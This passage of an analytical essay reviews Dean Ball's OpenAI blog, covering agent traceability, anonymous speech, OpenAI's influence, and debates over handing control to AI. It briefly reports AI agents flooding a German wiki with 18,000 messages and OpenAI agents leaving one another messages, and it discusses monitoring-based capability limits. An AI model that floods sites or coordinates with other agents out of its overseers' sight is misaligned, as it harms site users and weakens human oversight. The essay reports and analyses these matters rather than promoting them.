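Whoever can open the credentials can find out who is behind any registered agent, a weakness he and his colleagues acknowledge. Nothing technical in their system prevents a state that controls both agencies from combining the two halves of the record. The protection comes from the agencies' separate mandates and staff, and from the paper trail that two separate requests leave. The registry can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and so build a profile of that person.

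Ball's own argument strengthens this objection. Two agencies check each other only if the people in one can refuse an improper request from the other. If a government automated both and the same officials controlled the software, the rule separating the agencies would be a parchment barrier, and having two would offer no more protection than having one.

He and his colleagues offer a test for choosing a system. If private companies are the greater threat to users, the state can hold the records, which keeps names away from the companies. If the state is the greater threat, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal. They add that nobody should build a system like theirs where courts can't restrain the authorities. Ball fears both states and companies, so neither option fully addresses his concerns. People who hold their own credentials can also refuse to identify themselves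 after their agents cause harm.

A better option for Ball is to split the key mathematically among several holders. Five bodies could each hold a share, for example, with any three needed to open a record. A government would then have to win over or coerce three of them to open one improperly, and no single holder could block a proper request. He and his colleagues accept that this protects better against abuse than their own design, but they expect the state would in practice appoint the holders. It wouldn't have to appoint them all if the five were a court, a privacy regulator, a bar association, a consumer group and a university, although a sufficiently determined government could put pressure on every one. A frontier lab would be a poor choice, since OpenAI and its competitors have an interest in how strictly the rules apply to them.

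### Anonymous speech

Madison, Hamilton and Jay published the *Federalist* under the name Publius. The US Supreme Court mentioned them in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Chan and colleagues warn that linking AI agents to people could discourage people from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas, even if the names stay secret, because the threat of exposure may be enough to deter them.

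Someone whose name a court can reveal is therefore not anonymous. An official who wants to expose a crime by her own department may not trust a promise that only a judge can identify her. If bounded legibility is to protect her, the AI she uses to write her account should leave no record that anyone can open, not even a sealed one with strict rules.

Undark (2026) published a proposal that would take tracing further than Ball wants, with an "answerability chain" covering any agent that publishes, sends messages or puts pressure on someone in public. The concern behind it is reasonable, because one person with ten thousand agents can imitate a popular movement or flood a critic with abuse. The 18,000 messages on the German wiki show how easily agents can fill a website. But a rule that exposes that person would also expose a dissident who uses a single agent.

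Ball's narrower scope is the better starting point, and websites could still protect themselves. A forum could use personhood credentials to limit each person to one account and cap how often that account posts, without learning anyone's name. This would make it harder for one person to pose as many.

An agent's speech can itself do harm, as when it publishes a company's stolen customer files or posts a false report that ruins a small business. Courts already deal with similar cases involving anonymous people. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a town councilman couldn't unmask an anonymous online critic until he produced enough evidence to support his defamation claim. The same standard would work for the judge in the heating example. It would let the neighbour with a flooded flat learn the landlord's name, while preventing a politician from using a weak lawsuit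 to identify a critic.

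## OpenAI as publisher and as a centre of power

In his launch essay, Ball uses the Hugging Face incident as an example. He mentions "AI agents" and their "operators" but doesn't say that the operator was OpenAI, his employer. Most of his readers knew anyway, because OpenAI had admitted it a month earlier, and he may have had legal reasons to be brief. The omission is still awkward in an essay about power, and it raises the question of how freely he can write about the company.

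### Ball's editorial independence

Ball set out his terms in June, before he started the job. Nobody at OpenAI can approve or edit in advance what he writes in his newsletter, on X, or in a book that Penguin Press plans to publish in 2027. He can also publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. Ball wrote that he could not have taken the job without this independence.

There are exceptions. He may be unable to comment on lawsuits involving OpenAI, particularly if his work gives him inside knowledge of them, and he will not discuss future products or other confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to suit the role, as he had in the White House, but said he would decide this himself.

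Any employer would insist on most of this, but the exception for lawsuits matters more at OpenAI than elsewhere. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024 to challenge its move away from nonprofit control. Someone who writes about concentration of power would want to discuss that case, but Ball may not be able to.

The June terms don't protect Ball from losing his job, and they don't mention the OpenAI blog, which launched two months later. The blog's disclaimer identifies whose views a post contains, but not who can edit or reject it.

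A promise of independence is another parchment barrier unless the writer can defend that independence. Ball can, up to a point, because he has his own subscribers, he kept his fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, and his reputation would suffer if he became a spokesman. If OpenAI tried to censor him, he could resign and explain why, which would probably embarrass the company more than the article itself.

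This protects him against open censorship but not against self-censorship, where a writer avoids a subject because he likes his colleagues or wants to keep his influence. Ball also wrote that he didn't expect to differ starkly from OpenAI's leaders, since they share many of his objectives. If he is right, OpenAI will seldom need to censor him, because it hired someone who already largely agrees with it.

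OpenAI's past treatment of employees is a reason for caution. Until May 2024, the company threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Altman apologised after Vox reported on the agreements. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left because he thought OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. Kwon, now Ball's boss, told staff at the time that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, and that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. That view is reasonable for an executive, but it could also justify holding back research that makes the company look bad.

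### What OpenAI's leaders say about concentrated power

OpenAI's founders worried about concentrated power long before Ball joined. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The company's 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

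Recent statements by OpenAI and Altman assume competition. OpenAI's April policy paper acknowledged that the economic gains might go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. In August, Altman warned about a single company or government controlling AI.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman put their names to a longer statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and say they want many companies to succeed instead of one winning a race. They also propose two principles for shared standards:

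- There should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve.
- A developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

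This is more specific than anything in Ball's essay, but it would be difficult to apply. Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so every lab would need to use the same text and keep it out of its training data. Later training can also make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI partly anticipates this by recommending perplexity alongside other tests.

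The statement also doesn't rule out the kind of oligopoly Ball opposes. Five labs could compete hard for customers, agree on the safety rules among themselves and together control most of the economy. Altman and Brockman propose no limit on a company's size or what it can own.

### How much power OpenAI has

OpenAI doesn't dominate the AI industry, although Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. That December, Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had reached 40%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. By late 2026, many people in the industry saw Anthropic as the leader in capability too, according to an Axios report quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*.

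OpenAI could still become far larger. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at up to $1 trillion. Ball told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI would be a serious problem at $50 trillion. A listing would force the company to publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks, which would help outsiders check it. It would also bring in shareholders who expect growth and might not welcome a decision to slow down.

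OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before but a small fraction of what Meta spent. Brockman's political donations are much larger. He and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group campaigns against strict state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump.

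The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI isn't legally responsible for how they spend it. But a law that gives states less say over AI would help OpenAI whoever paid for the campaign. Brockman's donations are also hard to reconcile with the statement he signed about people staying in control, since few people can spend $25 million on politics. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, which supports AI regulation. The rival companies are checking each other, much as Madison might have hoped, but voters mostly see the result as advertising.

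The best evidence about power inside OpenAI comes from November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, as it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Despite the board's authority on paper, the employees had power because the company couldn't do without their labour.

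The employees' threat to resign illustrates Ball's argument well, although they also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned sale of their shares. If AI agents did most of OpenAI's research, such a threat would matter much less. A future board might then find it easier to remove a chief executive, but a chief executive could also more easily ignore staff who objected to a dangerous project.

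### Why a lab would publish the essay

OpenAI has commercial reasons to host writing like Ball's. *OpenAI: We feel your anxiety*, published in Faster, Please!, argued that the company's April policy paper served a public-relations purpose by telling worried readers that society could still shape what AI did to it, after years in which the industry had mostly promised abundance. The writer broadly favours rapid technological progress, so the argument doesn't come from hostility to the industry. Ball's blog may reassure people in a similar way.

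His essay is also fairly comfortable for an AI company to publish, because it focuses on the state and could leave readers more worried about the Pentagon than about OpenAI.

The Revolving Door Project, which put Ball in its "AI Villains" series, objects to people moving between government and the industries they dealt with there. Ball went from the White House to OpenAI in less than eleven months. The prospect of such a move can make officials reluctant to offend a future employer, but Ball's record doesn't fit that pattern very well. He attacked the government over Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, a few months before OpenAI hired him.

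The best defence of the arrangement is that some of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the labs. An outsider couldn't have known in May that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages. An employee who thinks about institutions might recognise the importance of such a warning sooner than a busy engineer would. Publishing the essay also helps critics, who can quote the head of OpenAI's own Strategic Futures team on oligopoly when the company next buys a competitor or opposes a state law. The disclaimer lets OpenAI reply that it never agreed with him, but that reply would be awkward.

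OpenAI's interests are a reason to check what Ball leaves out, though they don't affect whether his argument is sound. The largest omission is that he doesn't explain what would stop a company like OpenAI from becoming too powerful.

### The eternal complement

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski of OpenAI wrote the blog's next two posts, part of a series on the future economy. *The eternal complement*, published on October 1, is about what will be scarce once AI can produce huge numbers of good ideas. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published a summary and translation, *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路*.

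Asirvatham and Mokski's answer is the ability to carry ideas out. Galileo made his telescope from two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations from 14 countries. They call the laws, funding, supply chains and routine work behind such projects "institutional intelligence". They treat it as a complement to new ideas, so more of one makes the other more valuable. They cite research by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

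They then describe two possible futures. In a "civilization of depth", AI reasons and simulates so well that it needs few experiments. In a "civilization of width", nature is too complicated for that, and progress requires more and more laboratories, factories and energy. A superintelligent system might then design experiments in an afternoon that take a century to run.

The difference matters for Ball's argument because power would probably be more concentrated in a civilization of depth. The owner of the best model could then do without most of those who control laboratories, power stations and land, whereas in a civilization of width it would still have to bargain with them.

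Neither future guarantees ordinary people any leverage, because AI could also do the institutional work. Asirvatham and Mokski give three reasons people would still matter: a continuing duty to seek knowledge, a possible comparative advantage over machines in some tasks, and the creative diversity of individuals and groups. Comparative advantage could keep people employed without giving them leverage. In Restrepo's model, people still have jobs, but the economy would barely shrink if they stopped working.

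### The future of the firm

*The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski's second post, published on October 28, describes three ways that AI could enter a company's hierarchy. Asirvatham and Mokski began managing teams of AI agents at OpenAI at the age of 24. The table is based on a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, titled *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026).

| Scenario | Where the AI works | Who brings it in | Main effect |
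|---|---|---|---|
| The Promoting | Beneath each worker | The workers | Everyone becomes a manager, and the lowest human jobs disappear |
| The Interleaving | Beside human teams, under the same managers | Managers and executives | There may be fewer people, but their jobs become broader |
| The Layering | Between executives and workers | Executives | Information flows to the top, and decisions become more centralised |

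Asirvatham and Mokski expect parts of all three to happen. Their example of the Promoting is Jace, an accountant whose agents do the spreadsheets while he does roughly what his boss used to do. They argue that if AI can do 90% of a job, the worker may take on goals ten times as large instead of losing the job. For this to happen, they say, people must still add something to production and customers must want ten times as much of it. That demand is doubtful in accounting, since few companies want ten times as many accounts. Asirvatham and Mokski reply that other departments would also grow and need more accounts.

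The scenario has another weakness. Jace can supervise agents because he spent years doing the work himself. If entry-level jobs disappear, it is unclear how his successors will learn enough to notice when an agent gets the accounts wrong. Two young researchers at a leading AI lab may not be typical of people starting a career.

They end with four questions about companies in this transition:

1. Will firms have more red tape or less?
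2. Will workers have more agency or less?
3. Will firms shrink or widen?
4. Will differences in pay rise or fall?

Overall, they predict more agency for workers and many small firms, alongside giant AI holding companies. They offer no new data.

There is some early evidence that AI leads to smaller firms. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* cites a working paper by Kim and Koning, who found that new companies built around AI tend to have about 25% fewer employees than similar companies. The number of people running a business alone has also grown, but it has been growing since 2008, so AI can't be the only cause. Small firms also aren't necessarily independent. A million one-person companies would look decentralised in the statistics even if they all rented their models from the same two or three suppliers, which might be the giants that Asirvatham and Mokski predict.

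Their prediction about agency fits poorly with their theory of adoption. They argue that AI with a broader range of abilities is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. Workers have to find uses for a narrow tool, while an executive can directly deploy a system that does a whole team's work. If so, workers would have the most control over AI while it was limited, and would lose that control to executives as it improved. The Promoting may then be an early stage before the Layering.

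### Railroads and the managerial corporation

Ball predicted in August that AI would change companies as deeply as the railroad had. He cites nobody for this, but the standard history is Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977). Chandler found that American companies in 1840 had practically no middle managers, because the owners could run them personally. Railroads were harder to run this way, because trains often ran in both directions on a single track and a timetable mistake could kill people. After a fatal collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts divided its line among managers with clearly defined duties.

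Railroads also cost more than one family could pay, so thousands of shareholders owned them, and salaried managers ran them. Later in the century, manufacturers and retailers used the railroads and the telegraph to sell across the whole country, and needed similar hierarchies to handle the volume. Chandler's title refers to managers taking over coordination that the market, Adam Smith's "invisible hand", had done.

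Ball is right that a technology can change how companies work, but AI could have the opposite effect from railroads, which created a need for middle managers. In the Layering, AI does those managers' work. Ball's argument about rulers would then apply to executives too. Human managers can delay a foolish plan, leak a dishonest one or leave for a competitor, so an executive who replaced them with AI would face much less resistance.

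The railroads also concentrated power. In 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 110,000 people, while the US armed forces had fewer than 40,000. A railroad with no competitor in a district could set rates that ruined the farmers there. Congress began regulating the railroads in 1887, more than half a century after the first lines opened, and only after farmers had organised to elect sympathetic legislators. Workers fought back by refusing to work. During the great strike of 1877, local militiamen in Pittsburgh sided with the strikers, so the authorities brought in troops from Philadelphia, who killed about twenty people.

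Votes and strikes eventually gave the public some control over the railroads. Ball fears that AI will weaken both, so this history offers less reassurance that society will adapt to AI after a difficult period. People may have to write the rules for AI companies sooner than they did for railroads, while strikes can still do some damage.

Historians also disagree about how much technology shaped large corporations. Chandler explained these corporations mainly by their efficiency. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Organizing America* (2002) that railroads did not require such concentrated private ownership, and that weak government and favourable corporate law had allowed it. Ball's project makes more sense if Perrow is at least partly right. If AI alone determined the shape of companies, Ball's team could forecast the future economy but do little to change it.

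### Human primacy and the "silent consensus"

Ball developed his fifth principle, human primacy, in *The Silent Consensus*. The title refers to a belief he finds widespread in the AI industry, that machines will end up directing companies and governments because they will be better at it. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people share this belief because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. He "despises" it, and says that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". In his own vision, people use AI to ask bolder questions and expand what they can do. He argues that humans have a claim to stay in charge because they built civilisation, so in his view AI systems may join the conversation but it remains a human one.

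The Harvard Salient, which wants an account of virtue instead, also thinks the lecture reflects OpenAI's interests. It reports that Ball preferred industry agreements and incentives for AI companies over direct regulation, which he thought might drive development underground. The Salient infers that a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, would receive public money and a monopoly. Ball did not propose this, but any agreement on who may build the most powerful AI is likely to favour the companies that negotiate it. The Salient's other charge, that Ball can't tell people how to live because that would hurt OpenAI's business, is weaker. The Salient gives no evidence of pressure from the company, and Ball was defending individual autonomy before he worked there.

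It is uncertain whether the consensus exists. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handing control to AI, and that the share inside the companies is higher. This is one person's impression, and even 40% would fall short of a consensus. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, rejected the idea, according to thezvi. But Ball is describing what people expect more than what they want, so someone can oppose handing control to AI and still share the belief he criticises.

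By the end of November, the idea had become part of the rivalry between the labs. Axios reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz traced these attacks largely to OpenAI. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute such a view to him, and that the case against autocracy applied "word for word" to government by AI. There is no evidence that Ball wrote *The Silent Consensus* to hurt a competitor, and he had supported Anthropic in court that spring. But OpenAI still benefits if the public believes that it, unlike Anthropic, wants humans to stay in control.

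In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's post on the subject "excellent". He also argued that no lab has a workable plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligent AI exists, and that the only alternative he knows of is not to build it. OpenAI's November statement comes close to accepting this, since Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control to it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was less hopeful about the pressure on companies. He wrote that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up bringing the machine future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

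Ball's call in September to stop thinking of AI as a race addresses some of that pressure. If governments and companies believe that only the first to finish will matter, each has a reason to hand work to AI before doing so is safe. In its statement, OpenAI also rejects the idea of a race with one winner, but it insists that developers must keep competing commercially and nationally. That competition will make it hard for the company to slow down unless its rivals do too.

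### The blog's record

OpenAI's index of the blog listed three posts on November 10, and Ball added *The Silent Consensus* eight days later. Four essays in three months is a modest but reasonable output for a small new team. They have made Ball's questions more precise, especially the question of who would hold power inside an automated company.

The later posts are mostly forecasts and arguments about values, and do not yet include rules based on Ball's six principles. In August, Ball promised to explain "in as concrete terms as possible" how to balance the principles. That would mean deciding, for example, which AI actions need a traceable owner, or how large a share of the market one lab may have. OpenAI's most concrete proposal on human control, the limits based on perplexity, came from Altman and Brockman.

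The blog has also published little that would trouble OpenAI. Ball's complaint about the silent consensus covers the whole industry, and the posts have not discussed the company's internal governance, which was half of his team's mandate in June. Some of that work may be happening in private, where it could do more good than an essay, but outsiders can't tell. There is also plenty to write about publicly, from Brockman's donations to whether OpenAI's board could now remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.
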